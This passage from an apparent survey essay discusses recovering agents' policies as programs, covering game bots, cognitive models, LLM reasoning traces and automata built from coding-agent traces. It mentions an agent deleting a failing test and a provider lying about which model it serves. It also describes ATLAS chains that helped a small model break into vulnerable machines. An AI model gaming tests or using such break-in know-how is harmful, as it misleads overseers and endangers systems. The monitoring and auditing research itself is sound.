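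*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with one simple program and builds a population by repeatedly adding programs written to beat the existing ones. In each iteration, the system computes an equilibrium mixture of the programs it has so far. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules and either the source code of the programs in that mixture or a summary of how they behave, and writes a program to beat them. In some versions, the model revises this program in response to test results before it joins the population.

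The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 bots, most of them from old rock-paper-scissors competitions. When models wrote each program in one attempt, giving them summaries of the opponents greatly reduced the worst loss but did not raise the average margin. With the summaries, their strategies won by 130 points on average and lost by 67 to the most dangerous bot. Without any information about opponents, they won by 135 points on average, but their worst loss was 614.

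Their best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors at once and gives much more weight to those that have recently been successful. It also guesses how the opponent is predicting the program's moves, simulates that prediction to work out the opponent's next move, and plays the move that beats it. The same approach beat the frequency counter above, but here the program has to infer the opponent's method during the match.

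In Leduc hold'em, programs from the strongest search method won 110 points per match against a player that always calls, compared with 62 for an equilibrium strategy. They lost only about 4 points per match to the equilibrium strategy. But against a player that always folds when it can, they won 42 points, while the equilibrium strategy won 57. A program that adapts to its opponent can therefore do worse than one that doesn't, even when the opponent's pattern is very simple.

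The system can read its opponents' code during training because it wrote that code itself. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume the same access in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, updates two agents' programs in turn. A language model reads one agent's program, which stays fixed, and writes the other's, then revises the new program using error messages and scores from trial games. Lin and colleagues say the assumption is justified when the agents cooperate fully and have no reason to deceive each other, or when one system plays both sides.

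The method quickly found the best joint outcome in three small coordination games. In a grid world where two agents must collect food together, its results were unstable and got worse in later steps, so the system returned the programs from step 16, which had scored best.

A player facing a stranger could in principle recover the stranger's program from its behaviour, but the result would be less reliable than the real source code. Lin and colleagues give the example of a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which players can read each other's programs and cooperate only if the other program is equivalent to their own. This check is useless on a recovered program, which may match every recorded move and still lack the line of code that makes the real program defect.

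### Inferring an opponent and using what is known

A player can fail to exploit an opponent because it doesn't understand the opponent, or because it doesn't know how to use what it understands. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these two problems. In its version of hide-and-seek, two players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker scores 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite score. A language model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against each of several programs.

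The most important opponents are programs arranged in levels. The lowest, ToM0, learns how often the other player picks each option. ToM1 assumes its opponent learns like ToM0 and tries to anticipate that opponent's moves, and ToM2 considers opponents at both lower levels. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers can read each one's exact beliefs about the language model's next choice and the probability of the program's own next move.

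GPT-5.4 was then given records of past matches and asked for predictions. In one test, it had to choose an action 54 times, using an estimate of what the opponent believed.

| | With its own estimate of the opponent's belief | With the opponent's true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best action | 36 of 54 (67%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| Mean squared error of its forecast | 0.043 | 0.015 |

GPT-5.4 was clearly able to use correct information about the opponent, but its own estimates were much less useful. In a separate test with 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, while answering "50%" every time would have given 0.013.

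In a test that comes closer to having a recovered program, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules and had it update the opponent's internal state from round to round. Its predicted probabilities were within 0.001 of the true value on 52 of 54 occasions. So the model could itself run the opponent's program almost perfectly, although it couldn't work out the opponent's beliefs from the record alone. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to improve this inference by having a language model first draw a graph of how the opponent gets from observations to actions, and only then predict the next move. They report better results than with methods that do both at once.

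The seeker needs only one simple rule to turn a correct belief about the hider into a good move. If the hider expects the seeker to choose the first option, it will tend to choose the second, so the seeker should choose the second as well. The 96% in the table is therefore not evidence of deep strategic reasoning, and the test used only six matches.

For the same reason, playing well is weak evidence that a player understands its opponent. When the opponent has two options, forecasting one at 51% leads to the same choice as forecasting it at 99%. Xie and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 to state a prediction before acting raised its score as a hider against ToM2 by 9 points per match, but the score alone can't show whether the predictions were accurate. A challenger's win rate in RevengeBench has the same limitation, which is one reason to measure action distance separately.

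In RevengeBench's tournament, the difference between the recovered and oracle conditions reflects what the learner failed to infer. The difference between the blind and oracle conditions shows how well a challenger can use correct code. Both differences were small for GPT-5, but only because it could win without the code. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 had much more to gain from being told how its opponent worked. One likely reason is that ToM2 adapts to its opponent, so a simple counter-strategy stops working soon after the player finds it.

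### Copying proprietary systems

The same methods could be used outside games. Rahmani and colleagues warn that people could use them to reverse-engineer proprietary decision systems or, if the methods were extended beyond programs, to infer hidden processes from human behaviour. For example, a company could change its prices, watch how a competitor's pricing software reacts, rebuild the software's rules, and search for prices that provoke a costly response. Because the prices are public, the company would not need to break into the competitor's systems.

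Rahmani and colleagues limited RevengeBench to synthetic game programs and released it under terms that discourage adversarial use. Those terms can do little to stop someone from building a similar system, because the paper describes the procedure in full. Practical obstacles matter more for now. The benchmark's targets are fixed, but the owner of a real system could update it regularly, limit how often strangers can test it, or randomise some of its decisions.

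## Whether a recovered program explains the agent

A player can beat a target with the help of a reconstruction and still have no idea why the target acts as it does. Rahmani and colleagues hope that recovered programs will also make policies easier to interpret. For example, GPT-5's rule that a BattleSnake target breaks ties with a vertical move might explain why the target once went up instead of left. But that rule is the target's reason only if three premises hold:

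1. The reconstruction takes the same actions as the target.
2. It takes them for the same reasons, meaning that its actions depend on the same features of the situation, combined in the same way.
3. The target has a procedure short enough for a person to read.

Action distance tests only whether the actions match. The other two premises can fail even when the distance is zero.

### The same actions for different reasons

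A player called "content with three" ignores the other player's moves and cooperates if its own last score was at least 3 points. Like tit for tat, it cooperates in round 1.

| Last round | Own score | Tit for tat | Content with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | C | C |
| Only the other player defected | 0 | D | D |
| Only this player defected | 5 | C | C |
| Both defected | 1 | D | D |

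With Axelrod's payoffs, the two players behave identically after every history, so no probe opponent can distinguish them. Yet tit for tat retaliates against defection, while "content with three" reacts to low scores. If the organiser added 3 points to every payoff, nobody's incentives would change, but "content with three" would never again score less than 3. It would therefore cooperate for ever, even with a player that always defects, while tit for tat would play as before.

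The choice between these programs doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict matches with the usual payoffs, because there the two always agree. But people usually expect an explanation to cover what would happen if the circumstances changed, and the two programs would then behave differently. Even if no outside change could distinguish them, a change inside the player might, since a fault that corrupted the stored score would affect only "content with three".

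Most correlated features aren't as tightly linked as these two, so a long trace may include a few cases where one changes without the other. The learner can look for those cases or try to create them with a probe.

A reconstruction can therefore agree with its target in three ways, each of which needs its own test.

| Agreement | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive fidelity | The same actions in situations like those in the record | Compare actions in matches that the learner hasn't seen |
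| Agreement under intervention | The same actions after someone changes one feature and holds the others fixed | Change the payoffs, for example, and compare the target's response with the reconstruction's |
| Agreement with internal mechanism | Variables that correspond to states inside the target and affect its actions in the same way | Find such a state, alter it, and compare the result with altering the variable |

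A recovered program can match an agent's internal mechanism without having identical code. The Fortran and pseudocode versions of tit for tat differ line by line, but the other player's last move has the same role in both. RevengeBench's main score measures predictive fidelity. Probe opponents are also interventions, but they can change only what an opponent controls, which doesn't include the payoffs.

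### A simulated fish with known wiring

Good predictions can come from a wrong mechanism even when the learner has plenty of data. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) showed this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* using simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Its designers specified every connection in its neural circuit, so researchers can check a recovered model against the real mechanism. A language model wrote Python programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units, not the fish's movements. The programs used the units' previous activity, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. A search procedure kept refining the programs that made the smallest errors.

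The fish saw four patterns of motion. The search used three, and the researchers kept the fourth for testing. On new recordings of the same three patterns, the best program clearly outperformed established forecasting methods. But the programs found this way failed on the fourth pattern, and the connections they implied didn't match the circuit. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that the programs relied on statistical shortcuts, which are regularities that hold in the recorded conditions but aren't part of the mechanism.

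The researchers then told the search which units were connected, but not how strong the connections were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The resulting program worked on the fourth pattern and recovered the correct signs and approximate strengths of the connections. So a learner can recover a mechanism as code, but in this case it needed information from inside the target. Someone who sees only behaviour has no wiring diagram and usually has much less data than the activity of 36 units at every millisecond.

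The true mechanism can predict less accurately than a wrong one when it is run without the target's inputs. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the real circuit equations without the visual input, the simulated activity died away, and the errors were larger than those of a naive forecast that activity would stay at its average. A learner without access to the target's inputs may therefore reject the right program because a wrong one fits better.

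### Lookup tables and policies without a short program

A lookup table can match a target perfectly and still explain very little. The 1,023-row table for a ten-round match gives tit for tat's move after every possible history, so it also shows what tit for tat would have done if the other player had acted differently. But it doesn't identify the other player's last move as what matters, and it has no row for round 11. A reader could find the pattern by comparing rows, but then the explanation would be the pattern that the rows support, not the table itself.

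Sometimes, though, a table is the correct account. Chess programs play some endgames from tables that list the best move in every position with only a few pieces. Such a program moves its king to a certain square because the table lists that move. A short reconstruction that drives the enemy king towards a corner might be easier to read and match most of the moves, but it would be wrong about how the program chose them. To find out why the table lists a move, one would have to look at how the table was computed.

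A policy may not have a short program. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies that don't randomise, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. Fewer than one policy in eight million can therefore have a program that short. Neural networks don't learn policies at random, so this doesn't show that a typical network is impossible to summarise. But a network can store many special cases in its weights. If it does, the recovered program will either be too long for anyone to follow or be short and get the special cases wrong. The short program may still be a good explanation of the cases it gets right, as long as the user knows roughly how often it fails.

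Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. It can predict choices in other experiments, but it doesn't provide a readable procedure for making them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises treating this kind of predictive success as an explanation of human thought.

### Distilling neural networks into programs

Researchers have had some success turning neural policies into readable ones when they could query the network freely. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. VIPER builds on DAgger, an algorithm for learning to imitate an expert, and uses the network as the expert. The training gives more weight to states in which, by the network's estimates, a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. The trees did as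 well as the networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at a version of Pong. They were also simple enough for the researchers to prove facts about them, such as that the tree for a toy version of Pong never loses.

In the same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues proposed *programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning*. The method first trains a neural network on the task, which in their main test was driving a simulated racing car. It then searches for a program that behaves as much like the network as possible, within a template the researchers wrote. The programs drove more slowly but more smoothly than the network, and did better on unfamiliar tracks.

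That last result helps anyone who wants a program that drives well, but it also means that the programs weren't faithful accounts of the network, which handled those tracks worse. This mismatch is a problem if the network stays in charge and an engineer uses the program to explain what the network does. If the program replaces the network, the mismatch doesn't matter, because the engineer can read the code that is driving the car.

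In 2025 and 2026, researchers had language models write the candidate programs and turned to targets they can't query at will, including animals and people.

### Programs for human and animal learning

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used records of people, rats and fruit flies that repeatedly chose between options and received rewards. They adapted FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs, starting each time from ones that have scored well. Each program takes the last choice, the last reward and a memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. It also has adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate, which a separate procedure fits to each individual. For all three species, the discovered programs predicted choices better than the best existing models written by experts.

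*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends this work with a method called DataDIVER. The method first searches for the best-fitting program, however complicated, and then for simpler programs that keep a set share of that program's improvement over the handcrafted model. The researchers applied it to five datasets, the original three plus one of monkeys and one of rats.

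The measure of fit was the average probability (a geometric mean) that a program assigned to the choices subjects made. For subjects whose data weren't used in the search, the best-fitting programs raised this average by 5.8 percentage points in the human data, 1.4 points in one of the rat datasets, and about half a point in the other three. These programs did about as well overall as recurrent neural networks, which predict well but are hard to read. Earlier program searches, including the one by Castro and colleagues, hadn't reached that level.

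They measured complexity with *Halstead effort*, which estimates how hard code is to understand from the number and variety of its operations and variables.

| Program | Share of the improvement it had to keep | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | All | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
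| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | Easy to understand |

This is the most direct evidence on whether people and animals have procedures short enough to read. The low-floor programs were simpler on average than the experts' models, and nearly all the programs fitted better than those models. But the last part of the improvement in fit required code that the researchers often couldn't follow. They also rated readability by their own impressions and didn't test whether other readers could use the code to predict a subject's behaviour.

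A different approach is to keep the neural network but make it tiny. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units often outperform classical models of decision-making. This suggests that a few internal variables are enough to capture much of the behaviour in these decision-making tasks, although the tasks are simple.

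### What the human program predicted

In the human experiment, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. Standard models assume that people adjust their estimate of a key's value gradually,

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is the latest reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the recovered programs, they thought they saw this rule. They then had software delete or simplify one operation at a time and measure how much the fit suffered. This showed that the value of the chosen key could simply be overwritten by the latest reward, so that V ← r. The values of the other three keys drifted towards the average of recent rewards.

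The programs contained familiar names such as "learning rate", which probably came from the scientific literature that the language model was trained on. Readable code can mislead, because a reader who recognises a name may assume the usual mechanism. For one of the rat datasets, the programs typically included a second way of valuing actions that the researchers could usually remove with little or no loss of fit.

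Under the overwriting rule, when someone keeps pressing one key, only the latest reward counts in its favour. Older rewards have raised the recent average, and with it the value of the other keys, so the rule makes the surprising prediction that they encourage switching. In the human data, as predicted, a high reward on the last press made people more likely to repeat their choice, while high rewards from two to ten presses ago made them less likely to. The standard model didn't reproduce this pattern.

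Two of the programs also had a habit variable that resets to zero as soon as a person chooses a different key, and the data fit this as well. People who left a key for one turn were more likely to return to it if they had pressed it several times in a row, but only for runs of up to about five presses. After longer runs, the chance of returning fell.

These checks show that the recovered programs helped reveal real patterns that experts had missed. They don't show that people overwrite values in their heads, because both patterns come from the same dataset as the programs. The analysis of runs pooled all subjects, including those used in the search for programs. When the researchers combined several programs into one, they chose its forgetting rule partly because it reproduced the results for runs, so its match to those results isn't independent confirmation.

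An intervention would be a stronger test. An experimenter could award 80 points for the same key ten times in a row and then award 40. Under the overwriting rule, the key's value drops to 40, and the person should be strongly tempted to leave it. Under gradual learning with α at 0.3, the value drops only from about 80 to 68. If people left as readily as the overwriting rule predicts, this would be evidence against gradual learning at that rate, but weaker evidence against a rate close to 1, which is almost the same as overwriting.

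Testing for the internal mechanism requires looking at the brain. In the monkey experiment, new images occasionally replaced old ones. Earlier models treated a new image as if it had already earned some reward, so its appeal had to fade at the same rate as the memory of real rewards. Eight of nine recovered programs tracked novelty in a separate variable, which better explained the monkeys' strong initial interest in new images. If the monkeys' brains also track novelty separately, researchers should be able to find brain activity that follows novelty and not expected reward. They could also disturb that activity and see whether the monkeys' behaviour changes as the program's does when its novelty variable is altered. Kasenberg and colleagues propose tests of this kind and warn that a good fit doesn't guarantee the true mechanism.

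### Comparing people with language models

Researchers have also used recovered programs to explain why one group of agents performs better than another. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. They had four language models play the same bots and searched for programs that predicted each group's moves. The strongest language models won more often than people. In the recovered programs, both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro learn the value of each move and try to predict the opponent, but Gemini's program has a more elaborate model of the opponent. Gemini's program also takes account of what other moves would have earned.

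Wang and colleagues conclude that strong language models win more because they maintain more sophisticated models of their opponents. They also note that the recovered programs may not be the actual causes of the behaviour, so the conclusion is a hypothesis. It has some separate support, because the language models did better than people against the more complex bots, and beating those bots requires a good model of them. A further test would use pairs of bots that are equally easy to beat but differ in how much of the past a player has to track. If the explanation is right, the gap between people and language models should be largest for the bots that require the most tracking.

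### Looking inside a language model

When a language model's weights are available, researchers can look for the mechanism directly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model played 250 30-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed opponents. In each round it saw the payoffs, at most the ten latest rounds, and a statement that there was a 70% chance of another round.

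The researchers stopped the reasoning after each sentence, asked which of five types the opponent was and what the next move should be, and read off the probabilities of the possible answers.

| Opponent | Identified correctly before reasoning | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of the best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 94% |
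| Random | 0% | 26% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 35% |

The best move is to defect against the first three opponents in the table and to cooperate with tit for tat. By these figures, a program that always defects would match the model's moves about 82% of the time against those four. That is good predictive fidelity for one line of code, but the program contains nothing about opponents. The model made similar moves against the player that always cooperates and the random player, but reached them in different ways. Against the first, it usually identified its opponent correctly and then decided to defect. Against the random player, it usually got the opponent wrong and defected anyway.

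In the tit for tat results, when the model finished its reasoning with the wrong opponent in mind, it had held the right answer earlier in the same round 94.6% of the time. A learner that saw only the defections would miss this and might conclude that the model never considered tit for tat. But some of the wrong answers were reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history fits equally well with tit for tat, grim and a player that always defects.

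One weakness of these measurements is that asking a model about its opponent may prompt it to form a view it didn't have before. Das and Dube found that changes in the stated belief tended to come before changes in the planned move, but both could result from reading the same history. Their second method intervenes more directly. They removed single sentences from the reasoning and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In the example they describe in detail, removing the sentence that noted the opponent's steady cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model settled on its belief.

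A third method examines the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each position in the text, it lists 20 words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, either then or later. In one round against tit for tat, words related to exploitation appeared in these lists 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. Across all the games, in 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the lists but never in the written reasoning. A long text gives a word many chances to enter a list of 20, which makes that figure less striking. A concept can also be present in the activations without affecting the move. Testing for an effect would require removing the concept and checking whether the model acts differently, which Das and Dube leave for future work.

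Internal evidence can distinguish agents that behave identically, and it can show that an agent considered an option and dropped it. It can't show by itself that what it reveals affects the agent's actions. Behavioural evidence can, because an experimenter can change one feature of the situation and see whether the action changes. Behavioural evidence is also available for agents whose internals nobody can inspect, such as people and language models with secret weights. But it can't distinguish two procedures if no available experiment makes them act differently.

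The zebrafish study suggests a way to combine the two, since a little knowledge of the wiring was enough to guide the search to the right program. A learner could try the same with a language model by searching for a program that matches both the model's moves and its stated beliefs about the opponent. The program that always defects would fail this test because it has no beliefs to compare.

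## Predicting language-model agents from their traces

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a language model chooses between two moves. When the same model is a coding agent responding to a bug report, it can run any command and write any text. It then sees the command's output, which may be thousands of words long.

The agent may also act differently on two identical bug reports, because the model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. No program that names a single action can always predict such an agent correctly. Suppose the agent opens the failing test first in 60% of runs and searches the code first in 40%. The best prediction is right 60% of the time. A learner needs about 1,000 runs from the same starting point to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points.

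A language-model agent consists of a model and a setup chosen by its operator, which includes the instructions, the tools and what happens when a command fails. Changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour, so a reconstruction describes one model in one setup.

### Turning text into actions

A learner can count which action follows which situation only if situations recur. Researchers therefore replace each message in a trace with a label from a short list. Cho and colleagues label a message by the tool it calls or, if it calls none, by its sender and type of content. One of their datasets comes from SWE-agent, software that lets a language model fix bugs in code repositories. They sorted its 175 different commands into a few groups, such as "search", "edit" and "execute", which gave them 24 labels in total. Even with these labels, 82% of the 2,000 traces followed a unique path.

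The labels leave out most of what an agent does. An edit that fixes a bug and an edit that deletes the test that exposed it both get the label "edit". ROTE's predictions in Partnr had the same limitation, since they named a tool but not the object the robot would use it on.

The choice of labels also limits which patterns a learner can find. SWE-agent's developers had grouped its commands by purpose, such as reproducing a bug or finding the right file. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of 10 broad actions, divided into 46 narrower ones and then into 120 finer ones. They applied it to both the written reasoning and the commands in 100 SWE-agent traces, and found planning, evaluating and reflecting, which the developers' categories didn't cover.

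Labelling reasoning, however, takes more judgement than reading off a tool's name. Two researchers independently labelled 20 sentences about agents' behaviour, and Gao and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. Labellers who disagree about a step will give the learner different traces of the same run.

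### Merging histories by the last action

Cho and colleagues turn labelled traces into a finite automaton. They begin with a tree that has a separate state for every history in the traces, then merge the states whose histories end in the same label. For example, if a user makes a request and the agent searches, edits, searches again and executes the code, the states reached after the two searches become one.

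| History so far | State after merging |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | start |
| user | user |
| user, search | search |
| user, search, edit | edit |
| user, search, edit, search | search |
| user, search, edit, search, execute | execute |

The two histories that end in "search" become one state, which can lead to either "edit" or "execute". This creates a loop. The automaton now accepts a run with ten rounds of searching and editing, and one that goes straight from the first search to execution, although neither run occurred. It still rejects a run that starts with an edit, because no edit directly followed the user's request. With a full set of traces, a final step removes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

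The researchers applied this method to twelve public datasets with between 184 and 8,337 traces each. The tasks included repairing software, browsing the web, operating computers and phones, and serving customers. The automata had only 7 to 43 states because the method always produces one state per label plus a starting state, and the datasets had 6 to 42 labels. Their small size therefore reflects how the researchers labelled the messages and isn't evidence that the agents are simple.

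The last label is the only memory such an automaton has, which is enough for some policies. Suppose a trace of the prisoner's dilemma lists both players' moves in turn. The merge preserves tit for tat, because that policy's next move depends only on the other player's last move. It doesn't preserve grim, because after the other player cooperates, grim cooperates if that player has never defected and defects otherwise. The merge puts histories with and without a defection into the same state, so the automaton allows either move.

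### Gold's theorem

Cho and colleagues don't try to recover the automaton that generated the traces. They cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that this is impossible in general from positive examples alone. A positive example is a sequence the agent produced, whether or not it completed its task. A negative example would be a sequence the agent can never produce, and a log of its runs contains none.

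Suppose an agent alternates between searching and editing before it executes the code, and the learner wants to know whether the number of rounds is limited. The longest trace so far has five rounds. A learner that always guesses the largest number seen so far will never settle on the right answer if there is no limit. A learner that at some point settles on "no limit" may be wrong, because an agent with a limit of five could have produced the same traces. Later traces can't correct this mistake, since "no limit" allows everything that such an agent does. Any other method of guessing fails for the same reason, as long as the learner has to consider every possible limit as well as no limit.

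Angluin's L* avoids the problem because it has a teacher. If the learner proposed "no limit", the teacher would answer with a six-round sequence that the agent never produces.

The theorem concerns which sequences are possible and ignores how often they occur. If the traces are a random sample, their frequencies provide extra evidence. An agent that has reached a fifth round in hundreds of runs and never started a sixth probably has a limit of five. But frequencies are of little help with rare behaviour. If each of r transitions appears in at least a share p of all traces, the probability of missing at least one of them in N independent traces is at most

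r × e^(−pN).

For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions and p = 0.01, Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 traces bring this probability down to 5%. A transition that occurs in one run out of 10,000, however, has about an 85% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,600 traces used to build the SWE-agent automaton. If it appeared once, the method's last step would usually delete it.

### Replaying a trace and predicting a choice

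The researchers' main check is *replay fitness*, the share of a trace's labels for which the automaton has a matching transition. On new traces, fitness was at least 0.997 in every dataset. High fitness alone is weak evidence, because an automaton with a single state that accepts every label scores 1.000. One of the older algorithms in the comparison produced such an automaton. The merged automaton for grim would also replay all of grim's matches perfectly, but it could not predict whether grim will cooperate next.

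Predicting the next label means choosing one of the transitions that the automaton allows from the current state. Cho and colleagues chose the label that had most often followed that state. They also trained a small LSTM, a neural network that can use up to 50 earlier labels. The table shows how often each method was right on the same new traces from SWE-agent and tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

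| Dataset | Always the most common label | Automaton | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 49% | 66% | 85% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 31% | 69% | 80% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 27% | 73% | 81% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 33% | 62% | 81% |

Knowing the last label helps a great deal, but the LSTM's lead of 8 to 19 points shows that earlier labels matter too.

Some of the automaton's accuracy comes from steps on which the agent has no choice. The traces include replies from users and tools, and the message after a tool call is nearly always the tool's reply. In SWE-agent, replies make up about half of all labels and nearly all share one state, so the automaton makes the same prediction after a reply whatever the agent did before. The most common label accounts for 49.1% of steps and edits for 16.6%. Their sum, 65.7%, is exactly the automaton's accuracy. The automaton therefore apparently predicts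 every reply correctly and otherwise always predicts "edit", which is right for about a third of the agent's own choices. If the LSTM also predicts every reply correctly, it is right for about 70% of those choices.

Turn-taking also weakens another of the paper's checks. The automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of traces whose labels the researchers had shuffled. But shuffling usually leaves two of the agent's actions with no reply between them, so an automaton that encoded only whose turn it was would also reject most of these traces.

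Cho and colleagues report 100% accuracy on SWE-smith, another coding dataset. This is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that knowing the last label leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). If each label were always followed by its most common follower, no uncertainty would remain.

They also gave the automaton's probabilities to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it to predict the next label. On all eight datasets, this worked better than giving it typical sequences from successful runs, as an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory, does. But on the three customer-service datasets, GPT-4.1-mini was about 8 to 16 points less accurate than looking up the most common next label, although it was tested on fewer steps.

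### Predicting failure

Predicting whether a run will fail is easier in some ways, because the learner doesn't have to get each step right. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.94 on the telecom tasks, 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.70 on SWE-smith. Replay fitness alone was no better than guessing.

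The classifier uses how often a run visits each state, how surprising its transitions are, and the message lengths and error counts in each state. Message lengths and error counts aren't part of the automaton, whose states only group them. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier scored 0.813 with measurements for each state and 0.793 with features of the label sequence alone, so the states themselves added little there.

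The signs of failure depend on the task. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones, but on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs did so more often.

The researchers also simulated an alarm that stops SWE-agent runs when they cycle too much. On average it went off about a third of the way through a run, which could save a lot of computing time. Of the runs it flagged, 86% failed, but 84% of all runs failed, so the alarm was hardly better than stopping every run. With a much stricter threshold, every flagged run failed, but the alarm caught only 11% of the failures.

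### Recovering strategies with ATLAS

An automaton can keep more of the history if the learner merges histories according to what follows them. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (*ATLAS*, 2026) did this for an agent that looks for security holes. They recorded 20 runs by the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines and processed the runs in four steps.

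1. The language model read the runs and proposed categories for the agent's commands and the machine's responses.
2. It merged categories with similar meanings.
3. It labelled each step with a pair of categories, one for the command and one for the response.
4. An algorithm called Alergia arranged the labelled runs in a tree and merged histories whose continuations had similar frequencies.

The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each transition between states. Given enough traces, this kind of merge would preserve grim, because grim's continuations differ once the other player has defected.

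On one machine, the agent could take full control as soon as it discovered a misconfigured permission. The Markov chain shows that it did so immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first. For two other machines, the chains had 57 and 41 states, and the researchers reduced each to 7 by removing or merging the parts that mattered less for success. One of these reductions partly hid an important step, reading a particular file.

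With 20 runs per machine, many of the transition probabilities must rest on only a few runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and don't test whether the chains predict new runs. They used the chains to guide a much smaller model, Ministral 14B, one step at a time. With this help, Ministral took control of the machines in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without it. But the hints came from earlier runs on the same machines and drew on commands that DeepSeek had often used there, so the result shows that the chains preserve ways to break into these machines but is weaker evidence that they capture how DeepSeek decides what to do.

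### Which model is behind the agent

The traces from tau2-bench come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from all four models' traces, and it replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. This is not very surprising, since every model had contributed to the automaton. In a stricter test, they built an automaton from one model's traces and replayed another's on it, and the average fitness was still between 0.96 and 0.99. Failure predictors transferred less well, and their average AUROC fell from 0.88 on the same model to 0.79 on a different one.

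They conclude that, in these tasks, the tools and surrounding software shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. The models seem to differ mainly in how often they take each path. A learner needs those frequencies to predict a particular model, but a perfect replay doesn't test them.

Probes designed to cause errors can make the differences between models much clearer. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) try to identify which model an agent uses when its provider may be lying about it. An auditor tells the agent to pass an awkward string of characters to a tool without changing it. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and some garble the string, so the tool rejects it. The agent tries to repair the call, and the auditor records the repairs in order. For each of six candidate models, Zhao and colleagues had already estimated the probability of each type of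 first error, and of each repair given the one before. They choose the model that makes the recorded sequences most probable.

| Evidence used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| First result only | 66.8% |
| Repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| First result and repairs in order | 96.0% |

The first result couldn't distinguish two sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, because they divide text in the same way. But their repairs differed. The smaller model tended to shorten the text and get stuck in a loop, while the larger one more often fixed the underlying formatting problem. The 96.0% required 50 probes, but 10 were enough for 92.8%.

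The test was fairly demanding in one respect, since the five substitute models had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o, but the tools and retry rules stayed the same throughout. The method also assumes that the true model is one of the candidates, so it would attribute a seventh model to one of the six. All six are now old. An auditor who identifies the model still doesn't know what instructions the operator has given it.

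### Targets that change or suspect a test

These methods pool many runs and treat them as if one fixed policy produced them all. A language model with fixed weights, instructions, tools and sampling settings does have a fixed policy if the state includes everything in its context. The policy can still seem to change during a run. For example, an agent that has read an error message may act differently from then on, for reasons that a short list of labels doesn't record.

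An agent's policy changes when a provider updates the model, an operator rewrites the instructions, or the agent saves notes that it will read in later runs. A learner that pools traces from before and after the change may recover a mixture that describes neither policy. Using only recent traces avoids this but leaves less data.

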